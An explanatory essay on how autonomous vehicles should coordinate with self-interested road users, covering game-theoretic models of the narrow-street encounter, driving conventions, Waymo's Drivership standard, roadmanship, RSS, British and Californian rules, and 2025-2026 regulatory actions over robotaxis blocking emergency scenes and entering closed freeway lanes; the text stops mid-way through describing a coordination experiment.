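# How autonomous vehicles should behave among self-interested road users: coordination, negotiation and fairness beyond collision safety

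## Why sharing a road is a problem of strategy

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving in the conditions it is approved for. AVs drive in mixed traffic, which means they share roads with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Most of these people are self-interested in the ordinary sense that they want to complete their own trip quickly, safely and comfortably, without wishing anyone else ill. Work on AVs has concentrated on preventing collisions. This leaves open how an AV should behave toward other road users when a crash is unlikely, including who should go first and how much delay one vehicle may impose on another.

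Suppose cars are parked along both kerbs of a residential street, leaving room for one moving vehicle. A northbound car and a southbound car reach the narrow stretch at about the same moment, and both slow down. When 1News asked New Zealand's transport agency and its Automobile Association (AA) who has to give way, it learned that the national road code has no definite answer (*No room to pass*, 2025). The agency's advice was to slow down, assess the situation and give way where necessary. Two drivers can both follow that advice and still end up facing each other at a standstill, because the sensible action for each depends on what the other is about to do.

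### How an AV drives

Suppose the northbound car is an AV. Its software does three jobs many times a second. Perception turns the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, showing parked cars, a gap by a driveway and an oncoming car 40 metres away. Prediction estimates what each moving object will do over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning compares the paths the AV could take and picks one for the steering, motor and brakes to carry out. Some developers train a single neural network to do most of the processing from sensor data to steering, but the network must still do all three jobs in some form.

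*Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles on Narrow Roads* (2024) describes a planner for this kind of street. The planner draws boundaries around the road edges and stationary vehicles, finds the gaps between them, and selects a gap and a path into it so the AV can pull over and let oncoming traffic pass.

A planner ranks possible paths using a reward function, a formula that scores the AV's behaviour and that engineers train or program the software to maximise. A crude one might subtract one point for each second the AV is delayed, five for hard braking and a million for a collision. Anything the formula leaves out has no influence on the choice of path, and this one leaves out the time the southbound driver spends waiting.

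Predicting first and planning afterwards works well for objects whose future does not depend on the AV. But the southbound driver is also predicting and planning, and takes the AV's movements as evidence. If the AV edges forward, that movement may itself invalidate the forecast the AV made a moment earlier. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with choices that depend on each other in this way.

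### The narrow street as a game

A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The participants are called players, and a payoff is a number for how good a result is for one of them. For the narrow street, it is simpler to count seconds of delay, so lower is better. Each driver can go or yield. The figures here are illustrative, and each cell gives the northbound driver's delay first.

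| | Southbound goes | Southbound yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound goes** | 20, 20 | 0, 4 |
| **Northbound yields** | 4, 0 | 6, 6 |

If one driver goes and the other yields, the first loses no time and the second loses 4 seconds. If both yield, they wait before starting again and lose 6 seconds each. If both go, they meet halfway, have to reverse, and lose 20 seconds each.

A player's best response is the choice that serves them best given what the other player does. The best response to a driver who goes is to yield, which loses 4 seconds rather than 20, and the best response to a driver who yields is to go, which loses none rather than 6. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. The table has two Nash equilibria, the cells in which exactly one car goes. The pair loses only 4 seconds in total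 in either cell, but each driver would rather be the one who goes. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes games like this as complementary coordination, in which the players do well by taking different actions, as dancers do when one steps forward and the other back.

Two strangers cannot tell which of the two equilibria they are in. Their positions are identical, so any reason for one to go is equally a reason for the other. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, both act unpredictably. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver goes. A driver who goes then loses 20*p* seconds on average, and one who yields loses 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which is 6 − 2*p*. The two are equal when 22*p* = 6, so *p* = 3/11, or about 27%. If drivers went more often than that, yielding would lose less time, and if they went less often, going would. Drivers don't have to randomize deliberately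 for this to describe a real street. It is enough that about three in eleven go and that nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Both drivers yield in (8/11)², or 53%, of meetings, and both go in (3/11)², or 7%. In the remaining 40%, one goes and the other yields. Each driver loses 60/11 seconds on average, or about 10.9 seconds for the pair. Together they would lose only 4 seconds if they could settle who goes first.

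More caution does not reduce the lost time. If meeting halfway delayed each driver by 60 seconds instead of 20, each would go only about 10% of the time. Both would go in fewer than 1% of meetings, but both would yield in 82%, and the pair would lose 11.6 seconds on average, slightly more than before.

In *Coordination*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) analysed a closely related game, the crossroads game, in which two drivers approach a junction and each can slow down or maintain speed. The best outcome overall is for one driver to slow down and accept a slight delay. If both slow down, both are worse off because they still have to settle who goes first, and the worst outcome is that neither slows down. Game theorists call games with this structure leader games. In the better-known game of Chicken, a player who gives way would prefer that the other did too, whereas a driver who yields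 on the narrow street wants the other to go.

The model has each driver choose once, without knowing what the others will choose, but real drivers watch each other and adjust. It also assumes that drivers care only about their own time, but people differ in how much weight they give to someone else's outcome, a trait that psychologists measure as social value orientation (SVO).

### Coordination, cooperation and negotiation

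Coordination means settling on actions that fit together when several outcomes would work. When the southbound car yields and the northbound car goes, the two have coordinated. The southbound driver loses 4 seconds but makes no sacrifice, since going would have meant losing 20.

Cooperation also requires someone to accept a loss, or give up a gain, so that others or the whole group do better. Suppose the northbound car has arrived first and has a clear run, while five southbound cars are coming up in a line. If the northbound driver goes at once, each of the five must wait 4 seconds. If the driver instead waits 12 seconds to let them all through, the driver loses 12 seconds but saves the others 20 in total. Waiting is not the northbound driver's best response if drivers count only their own time.

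Road users negotiate when they settle who gives way by exchanging movements, signals or messages. Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations*, studied this at narrow passages where neither side has priority. They use "cooperation" more broadly, for any case in which road users manage a conflict between their goals. On a training area, 22 people drove through such a passage while an instructed driver approached from the other end. The participants went first in 75% to 83% of cases when the instructed driver stopped, or braked and flashed the headlights. They went first in 31% to 35% of cases when the instructed driver kept speed or accelerated, and in only 9% when the oncoming car slowed to 15 km/h but kept coming. The sample was small and almost entirely young men, but the differences are large and show how much drivers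 infer from a car's motion. An AV cannot simply stop and wait every time because, as Strelau and colleagues point out, both vehicles will be at a standstill if the other driver also wants to yield.

Coordination is easier when both vehicles are AVs. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) reports a method by which two AVs with a radio link slightly adjust their speeds well before a bottleneck, so that they arrive at different times and neither has to brake noticeably. The method requires both vehicles to have a radio link, which ordinary cars lack.

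Coordination problems also differ from social dilemmas, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. Suppose the parked cars belong to two neighbours who could each use a garage instead. Parking at the kerb saves the owner 10 seconds of manoeuvring, but each car parked there narrows the street and delays both neighbours by 7 seconds. Each neighbour therefore gains 3 seconds by parking at the kerb, whatever the other does. If both park there, each saves 10 seconds and loses 14, so both would have been better off using the garages. Even a neighbour who expects the other to use a garage does better by parking at the kerb. Bruns (2018) uses "social dilemma" more broadly, for any game in which individual incentives discourage cooperation that could benefit everyone, including Chicken.

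### Right of way as a convention

The two drivers on the narrow street lack a reason to treat their positions as different, and a convention would give them one. A convention is a regular way of resolving a recurring situation that each person follows because they expect others to follow it. The economist Peyton Young, in *The Economics of Convention* (1996), calls such a pattern "customary, expected and self-enforcing", and asks readers to imagine drivers who had to get out and negotiate which side of the road to take whenever they met.

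The standard analysis of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity is a convention in a population if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers general conformity provided that at least all but one conform. There must also be another regularity that would have served, which makes the convention arbitrary, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

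"Whoever reaches the narrow stretch first goes first" passes most of these tests. A driver who arrives second and expects the other to go does best by yielding, and also wants the other to go. "The northbound car goes first" would have worked too. The rule fits less well with Lewis's requirement that people have approximately the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Compared with mutual hesitation, going first on the narrow street saves a driver 4 seconds, while yielding saves only 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers call such cases impure coordination problems, because the players' interests partly conflict.

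Drivers still do better with the convention than without it. Under first come, first served, the pair loses 4 seconds per meeting, so a driver who arrives second half the time loses 2 on average. Even a driver who always had to wait would lose 4 seconds per meeting, less than the 5.5 that each driver loses without a convention. Self-interest is therefore enough to sustain it. *Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) cites the behavior of British drivers as evidence, since many who ignore the law on seat belts, or even on drink-driving, still keep to the left.

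A traffic light coordinates drivers in the same way, using hardware. Game theorists speak of a correlated equilibrium when players base their choices on a shared signal. In the encyclopedia's example, two friends want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. If each picks independently at random, they often miss each other, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. If both follow one coin toss, they always meet, and each one's expected payoff rises to 3/2. Drivers can use arrival order, slope or the colour of a light in place of the coin, provided that both see the same thing.

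The signal drivers use varies from place to place. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, by Sugden, lists three possible conventions for the crossroads, each of which has been used somewhere: the driver due to arrive first goes, the driver on the more important road goes, or the driver coming from the right goes. The two drivers cannot agree on one beforehand because they do not know each other, and by the time they notice the problem it is too late to talk. Following Lewis, Sugden argues that they rely on precedent, repeating what worked in cases that strike them as similar. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) quotes Sugden's example of a one-lane bridge on the way to work. Meeting the bridge for the first time, Sugden correctly guessed, by analogy with queues, that the driver closer to it would have right of way. An AV has to get such precedents from its designers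 or its training data, and a precedent from one city may mislead it in another.

Conventions also tend to become social norms, which are shared expectations about how people ought to behave. People disapprove of those who break them. Lewis thought this would happen because others can see that someone who breaks a convention is acting against everyone's preferences. For example, other drivers are likely to honk at someone who pushes past a car that was there first.

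### Where written rules stop

Traffic law turns some conventions into written rules, but these cover only particular layouts. California's *Vehicle Code section 21661* applies to narrow roads only on a slope, where the descending driver must yield and, if necessary, back up. In Britain, the Highway Code chapter *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* advises drivers on single-track roads to give way to those coming uphill "whenever you can", and warns that nobody has priority at unmarked junctions. In New Zealand, the AA's head of driver training told 1News that a driver with parked cars on their own side gives way, since they must cross the centre line. When cars are parked on both sides, no specific rule applies. Christoph Killing, whose team built a driving model for this situation, told Tech Briefs that it lacks the kind of rule that coordinates drivers at a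 four-way stop.

Traffic rules can also conflict. In Germany, a driver at an unmarked junction yields to traffic from the right, and a driver turning left yields to oncoming traffic. *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations* (Strelau and Deml, 2026) describes three cars arriving together at a T-intersection, the one from the left going straight on and the other two turning left. Each must yield to another, so none has priority by law. An earlier observational study cited in the paper found that such deadlocks made up 9% of the interactions at an intersection over five hours. That sample is too small to establish a general rate, but it suggests that these deadlocks do happen in real traffic.

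Drivers mostly fail to recognize that nobody has priority at such an intersection. Strelau and Deml showed 140 people simulated approaches to one and asked 33 of them who had right of way. Most answers were wrong, typically because people applied the right-before-left rule but forgot the rule about left turns, and so gave priority to the car from the right. Three drivers may therefore each be confident but disagree about who goes first, and an AV that correctly identifies the lack of priority still cannot predict from that alone what the others will do.

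Priority can also pass from one road user to another. Under Austrian traffic law, as reproduced by the legal database JUSLINE, a vehicle that stops gives up its priority, whatever the reason for stopping (trams at their stops are an exception). An AV that stops there out of caution has therefore legally yielded to the others.

### What a collision count registers

Evaluation of AVs began with collisions for good reasons. Collisions are the worst thing a car can do, they leave damage that an investigator can inspect, and they can be compared with police and insurance records on human drivers. A 6-second delay leaves no such evidence. Strelau and Deml note that no specific accident statistics exist even for the three-car deadlock.

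None of the four outcomes in the narrow-street table is a collision, so a collision count can't distinguish between one car waiting while the other goes, both waiting, and both having to reverse. Over a thousand meetings, drivers with a convention would lose about 67 minutes between them and drivers without one about three hours, but their safety records would be identical. Robotaxis (AVs that carry paying passengers) have been in stand-offs, in which vehicles block one another and none resolves it. A stand-off without contact adds nothing to the collision count, however long it lasts.

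## What counts as good driving when nobody is hit

Companies, researchers and lawmakers have proposed several standards for judging encounters that end without a crash, such as stand-offs. These standards agree about most ordinary driving but differ when safety, the law and other people's convenience conflict.

### Drivership: meeting other people's expectations

The robotaxi company Waymo calls its standard for good driving Drivership. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Being good (at driving)* after reviewing earlier descriptions of good drivers, which mention qualities such as courtesy, assertiveness and fuel efficiency. They found no agreement on which qualities matter most. ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of AVs, calls for "respect and kindness to other road users", which they consider laudable but of little practical help. They start instead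 from what road users expect of one another, and in their view a driver, human or machine, drives well when its behaviour matches society's expectations.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of expectation, two of which come from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. An empirical expectation is a belief about what people will do, usually formed from experience, and a normative expectation is a belief about what people ought to do. The two differ widely for drunk driving. In the US in 2022, 30% of drivers killed had more than 0.08% alcohol in their blood, so people know that some drivers are drunk, but they think that nobody should be. The gap is small for infant car seats, since a 2021 study found 98.8% of children under one riding in them.

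Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* adds a third kind of expectation to Bicchieri's two. It is the furtherance expectation, a belief about what people could do to improve the road system. The paper gives sober driving as an example, because it would save lives as well as being what people owe each other. A minor freeway crash involves all three kinds. From experience, people expect that one driver may flee while the other stays where the cars collided. They think both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. Researchers and police would prefer both to leave at the next exit and stop there, which causes less congestion and makes a second crash less likely.

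Drivership is based on normative expectations that society widely shares and that cars can physically meet. An expectation that cars stop from 60 mph within 75 feet does not count, because the average car needs 132 feet and the record is 86 feet.

Some of these expectations are "safety-centric" and concern behaviour that directly affects the chance of injury. Others are "socially aware" and concern driving customs where injury is unlikely. For example, a lane change that drivers in one region resent as cutting in may be normal in another. The paper ranks safety first, so discourteous driving can still count as Drivership if it is safe, but unsafe driving never can, even if it is courteous.

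That ranking is sensible when safety and courtesy conflict, but in most encounters they don't. Suppose a robotaxi always went first through narrow stretches of road, keeping a safe distance. It would save 4 seconds each time by making someone else wait, and we couldn't use the ranking to judge whether it drove well.

The philosophical basis is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that people should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues argue that road users are well placed to find such principles because most of them switch between driving, walking and cycling. A robotaxi never switches roles, so its developer has to supply the expectations that people learn by doing so.

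Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, so the company has helped write a standard by which others will judge its cars. Some of its provisions could favour the company. The paper says that a risk can be reasonable even if it leads to a severe collision, provided the driver showed proper Drivership, and that a breach of expectations does not by itself indicate a safety problem. Both points are defensible, since a careful driver can be hit by a reckless one and rudeness often endangers nobody. But whoever decides what society expects also decides which crashes count against the company. The paper calls for building consensus with the public and policymakers, but also suggests that developers set internal benchmarks for obeying road rules.

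The standard also gives no answer where society has no settled norm. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues confine Drivership to strong, stable norms that most people follow. As an example of an unsettled question, they cite hands-free phone calls, which 19% of people in one survey thought dangerous and 42% wanted to ban. Robotaxis also create situations too new for norms to have formed, such as where an empty car should wait between passengers on a crowded street.

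### Roadmanship: driving as people do

Drivership grew out of roadmanship, an idea that Laura Fraade-Blanar and others at the research organisation RAND proposed in 2018. Roadmanship means driving safely without creating hazards and responding well to the hazards that others create, "regardless of legality". The RAND researchers also asked whether a vehicle "plays well with others", but the measures they suggested, such as hard braking and time to collision, all concerned safety.

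Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022), in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, tried to quantify the idea at Mcity, a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan. Their example was a left turn across oncoming traffic. Traffic rules require the driver to yield and proceed when safe, but they don't specify whether an engineer should make the car wait for a gap of 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Peng and colleagues proposed basing the choice on what human drivers do, so that an AV's behaviour would be statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

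Researchers trained a neural network to locate vehicles in footage from a public traffic camera in Jackson, Wyoming. They collected more than 5,000 gaps in traffic that drivers had accepted or rejected, about 2,000 of them on snowy days. A model that used only the distance to the oncoming car predicted the driver's decision correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for one that used only the time until that car arrived. Drivers who crept forward while waiting accepted shorter gaps than those who had stopped. Snow and the length of the wait made no noticeable difference. At roundabouts, where the team collected more than 22,000 decisions, time predicted them as well as distance did.

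Peng and colleagues suspect that human eyesight explains the difference. A car on a roundabout crosses the driver's field of view, which makes its speed easy to judge, while an oncoming car only seems to grow larger. If so, a driver turning left treats a car 60 metres away much the same whether it is doing 36 km/h and will arrive in 6 seconds or doing 72 km/h and will arrive in 3. An AV can measure the speed directly, so it would be copying a mistake if it imitated human drivers here. But an AV that judged gaps by time alone would refuse some gaps that the driver behind expected it to take. The researchers also acknowledge that the result comes from a single intersection.

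Caution that other drivers don't expect can also lead to crashes. AV companies reported 105 crashes to California in 2019, about one every 27,000 miles, and in most of them a human driver hit the AV from behind or sideswiped it. Police reports show about one crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, though the comparison is loose because many minor crashes go unreported. Peng and colleagues think some of the AVs were too cautious and strayed too far from normal driving. The AVs appeared not to be at fault, but different driving might have prevented some of the crashes.

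### Right of way is given, not taken

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes the opposite approach to copying people. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driving software, published it in 2017 as a set of formal rules for who is to blame in a crash. There are five:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
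- Be careful where visibility is poor.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The formal RSS rule about the car in front sets a minimum gap based on the worst plausible case. Suppose an AV follows another car, both are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s². The AV takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime, and then brakes at only 4 m/s². It covers 7.75 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is moving at 16 metres per second, and it needs another 16²/(2 × 4) = 32 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.1 metres. The AV must therefore keep a gap of at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 metres.

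Under the right-of-way rule, having priority never excuses an AV for a crash it could have avoided. If another car runs a stop sign, an AV with priority must still brake. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues place RSS among the models that guarantee, given their assumptions, that no crash would happen if every driver followed the model. That is a stronger safety guarantee than either Drivership or roadmanship provides.

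RSS does not account for lost time. None of the four outcomes on the narrow street breaks an RSS rule, as long as two cars meeting halfway stop short of each other. The 2017 paper warns that overly defensive driving would confuse people and block traffic, but the rules set no limit on how long a car may wait. They also don't determine which car should yield when neither has right of way.

### The careful and competent driver

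Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up a statement of safety principles, which must aim for AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer with AVs than without them. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act leaves the details to the statement. In June 2025 the government called for evidence on what the statement should contain. At the time, it aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

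A careful and competent driver is a higher benchmark than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The phrase echoes the British offence of careless driving, which means driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A related offence, driving without reasonable consideration for others, requires only that the driving inconvenienced someone, so some discourtesy has long been an offence in Britain even when it endangered nobody. The Act's comparison with human drivers mentions only safety, but its requirement to drive legally could also rule out inconsiderate driving.

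The phrase "careful and competent driver" has proved difficult to turn into something an engineer can test. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a 2024 study that lists ten qualities of such a driver, including patience, communication and coordination as well as caution. Japan's car manufacturers built a narrower Careful and Competent Driver Model, which simulates how such a driver would react to certain hazards and appears in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. When other researchers compared the model with recordings of real drivers, it generally responded to the hazard later than the drivers did. A second model in the same regulation responded earlier. Both models deal only with avoiding collisions, so they do not measure most of the ten qualities.

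### Pavements, speed limits and crowds

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart advise on law reform. In a 2018 consultation paper on AVs, they asked whether these vehicles should be able to do three things that written rules restrict but human drivers sometimes do.

One was mounting the pavement (the sidewalk) to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving. Under the Highway Code, drivers must not drive on a pavement except to reach property or in an emergency, and they should avoid mounting the kerb when making way for an ambulance. Avoiding a collision is the easy case. If the pavement is empty, all the standards support using it, and the last RSS rule does so directly.

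Breaking a rule to keep traffic moving is harder to judge. On the narrow street, two wheels on the pavement might let both cars pass at once, and an AV that copied local drivers would mount the kerb wherever they did. Drivership doesn't settle whether it should, because a driver in the queue and a wheelchair user on the pavement expect different things. A 2022 California regulation, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, requires an AV to obey the vehicle code except when breaking it is necessary for the safety of its occupants or other road users. Under that rule, a car could swerve onto the pavement to avoid a crash but not to shorten a queue.

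The commissions also asked whether an AV might exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police accept. Police guidance generally suggests enforcement from 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. An AV that stays at 30 while everyone else does 34 will hold up traffic and tempt people to overtake, which is a reason to let it keep pace. But a company that programs its AVs to do 34 has decided in advance that its whole fleet will break the law, unlike a person who breaks it once by drifting up to that speed.

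Fraade-Blanar and colleagues argue against keeping pace with speeding traffic, which copying human drivers would favour. They class speeding as something people expect of drivers but do not think right, and describe the norm as a safe speed "anchored by the posted limit". Planned speeding would also be hard to reconcile with the British Act's requirement of an acceptably low risk of infractions. RSS, however, permits 34 mph as long as the car leaves a longer gap.

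The hardest question was whether a developer may ever program an AV to edge through pedestrians in a way that risks injuring someone who does not move. Outside a stadium after a match, a car that waits for a clear path may wait a long time. Human drivers creep forward, and people step aside partly because they cannot be sure the driver will stop. An AV that follows RSS may creep too, but it must always be able to stop, because pedestrians give it right of way only by moving. Its creeping is then only a request to pass, and pedestrians who know the car will stop can refuse without risk.

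The commissions were asking about driving that goes beyond that and carries a small but real chance of contact. Drivership's ranking of safety above courtesy counts against this, and so does contractualism, since a pedestrian could reasonably reject a principle that lets a car threaten them to save its passenger time. But people whom a court would call careful and competent do edge through crowds, so the British standard, read literally, might allow an AV to do the same.

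### What regulators have acted on

American regulators already judge AVs on more than crashes. Collisions still prompt investigations, as when a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school. But when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, investigated how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, it covered any case of passing a bus that had its stop arm out or was preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, whether or not the car hit anyone.

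Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before it had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A recall of driving software usually means an update sent to the whole fleet. The report also mentions features designed to keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles. People expect drivers to make way for an ambulance and to stay put behind a school bus, and a planner needs to identify which expectation applies.

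In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of AVs driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The letter cites no collisions. NHTSA considered the delay itself dangerous because "every second matters" to paramedics and firefighters, and noted that human drivers who obstruct them face fines and even jail. It also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, calling the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". Emergency service leaders had told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, were "backsliding", as Leong (2026) reported in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*.

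California had tightened its own rules in April, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes the new powers, none of which depends on a crash. Police can now cite the company that owns an AV for a traffic violation. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order an AV fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

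Waymo's driving on freeways led to the most serious action, the recall earlier in 2026 of 3,871 robotaxis that could drive at speed into construction zones. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, attributed the problem to a failure to recognise the zones, to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, or to both. A car that gives too much weight to avoiding one hazard can therefore drive into another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the risk as an increased potential for collisions.

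The problem returned that autumn, when robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

Also on 6 November, a Waymo robotaxi met a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. In a traffic break, California Highway Patrol cars slow or hold the traffic behind them so that crews can work on the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the robotaxi approaching the stopped line, edging toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap, and the robotaxi went back to waiting. Potter reports no contact and no citation.

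The robotaxi did not obviously violate RSS, provided that it kept its distance from the patrol cars. It drove badly by the other standards, because people expect drivers to stay behind the police and human drivers almost always do. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls first encountering a traffic break without knowing what it was, and staying behind the patrol cars anyway because their lights and swerving made the meaning plain. Hogan concludes that driving is "a social behavior" as well as a matter of rules. Passing the patrol cars is also physically dangerous, because the car may reach workers who believe the road is empty.

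California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its grounds were repeated incursions into construction zones, including by three cars on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the attempt to pass the traffic break (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The ban covers carrying passengers and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). To return, Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

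On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy.

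The freeway ban and NHTSA's letter therefore rested on conduct that could get someone hurt, not on crashes. In Drivership's terms, they enforced safety-centric expectations. Delay counted when it held up an ambulance, but neither action covered delay to ordinary road users, such as the passenger Potter mentions who reported being stuck behind a cluster of Waymos for 50 minutes.

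## Coordination: settling who goes first

Ordinary delays often begin when two road users fail to settle who goes first. People usually settle this through how they move, without speaking. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, names five elements of this communication: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these elements to make or accept offers, ask for something, or show that they are in a hurry.

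### Offers and requests made by moving

Suppose the southbound driver on the narrow street wants to yield. Slowing down 50 metres before the parked cars, long before it is necessary, shows the northbound driver that the way is clear, and the northbound car may not have to brake. Braking hard at the last moment leaves the southbound car in the same place, but by then the northbound driver may have stopped too. A driver who stops a car's length short of the narrow stretch leaves room for the other to come out, while one who stops with the bumper already in it seems to be waiting to go. A driver who creeps forward at a junction is asking to go next. A driver who leaves a gap in a queue is offering it to someone waiting in a side road, who accepts by pulling out.

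Slowing down alone may not be enough to show other drivers that a car is yielding. In the narrow-passage experiment by Strelau and colleagues, drivers rarely went first when an oncoming car slowed but kept coming.

A planner that treats other people only as obstacles produces the same movements for different reasons. It slows because a pedestrian is close to its path, stops because its forecasts have become uncertain, and sets off again when the path looks clear. People outside the car can't see those reasons, so a pedestrian takes the slowing as an offer to cross, and a driver at a junction assumes that a stopped car is yielding. The planner can also miss other people's offers, since someone standing at the kerb to let the car pass may be in the same place as someone about to step out.

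Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes the result, which Brown has filmed at four-way stops in the US. An AV stops and takes a very long time to decide. When it finally moves, another car sometimes moves at the same moment, probably because its driver has waited a reasonable time and concluded that the AV is yielding. The AV then stops again, and the other driver can no longer tell whether it is going.

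Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who films self-driving shuttle buses from on board, told Stockholm University that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A vehicle that stops because its software can't decide still sends a signal, and people act on it. Pelikan advises that a vehicle should recognise when people are making space for it and accelerate promptly. In *Stopping Aside*, Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023) studied video of pedestrians who made space by stopping to one side to give way to a self-driving shuttle on trial as public transport.

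### The "halting problem" study

In 2023 Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen presented *The Halting Problem*, a study of how these misreadings unfold. Companies treat their cars' road performance as a trade secret, so the researchers analysed 18 hours of YouTube footage from 70 videos by enthusiasts trying out self-driving cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

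In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows as it approaches. The two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

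The family could reasonably read the slowing as an offer, and the stop as the same offer repeated after they had declined it. The car then moved off just as they accepted. The planner may have stopped the car because people were standing close to the road, and restarted it because they had stood still long enough that the planner predicted they would stay there. This explanation is inferred from the car's movements, and the video cannot confirm it.

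A selection of public videos can show that a kind of failure happens and how it develops second by second, which a crash record can't. But it doesn't show how often the failure happens, because enthusiasts choose which drives to film and post, and an awkward stand-off makes a better video than an uneventful trip. The study also doesn't give a rate for human drivers, who misread each other too. The software in the videos dates from 2023 or earlier, so as a measure of what AVs can do, the study is now mainly of historical interest.

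It is still useful as a list of causes. Brown later wrote that the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping, even when it was as ordinary as a driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone slightly out of place. There were also bigger blockages in the same period. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a post about six cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, that had stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road.

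### An experiment on who goes first

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simple computer game at Tsinghua University in Beijing to collect 3,456 encounters and study what separates smooth ones from failed ones. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, moving along straight paths that crossed. Players could change only their speed, using the plus and minus keys, and a round lasted about six seconds.

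The 96 participants came in groups of three. In each round, two members of a group played each other while the third played a program, and nobody knew who their opponent was. Each person played 108 rounds, 72 of them against another person.

Each player started a round with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until none were left. The first to get across earned another 50. A collision left the car with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. A pair's combined score was therefore between 50 and 150 if they avoided a collision and −250 if they didn't.

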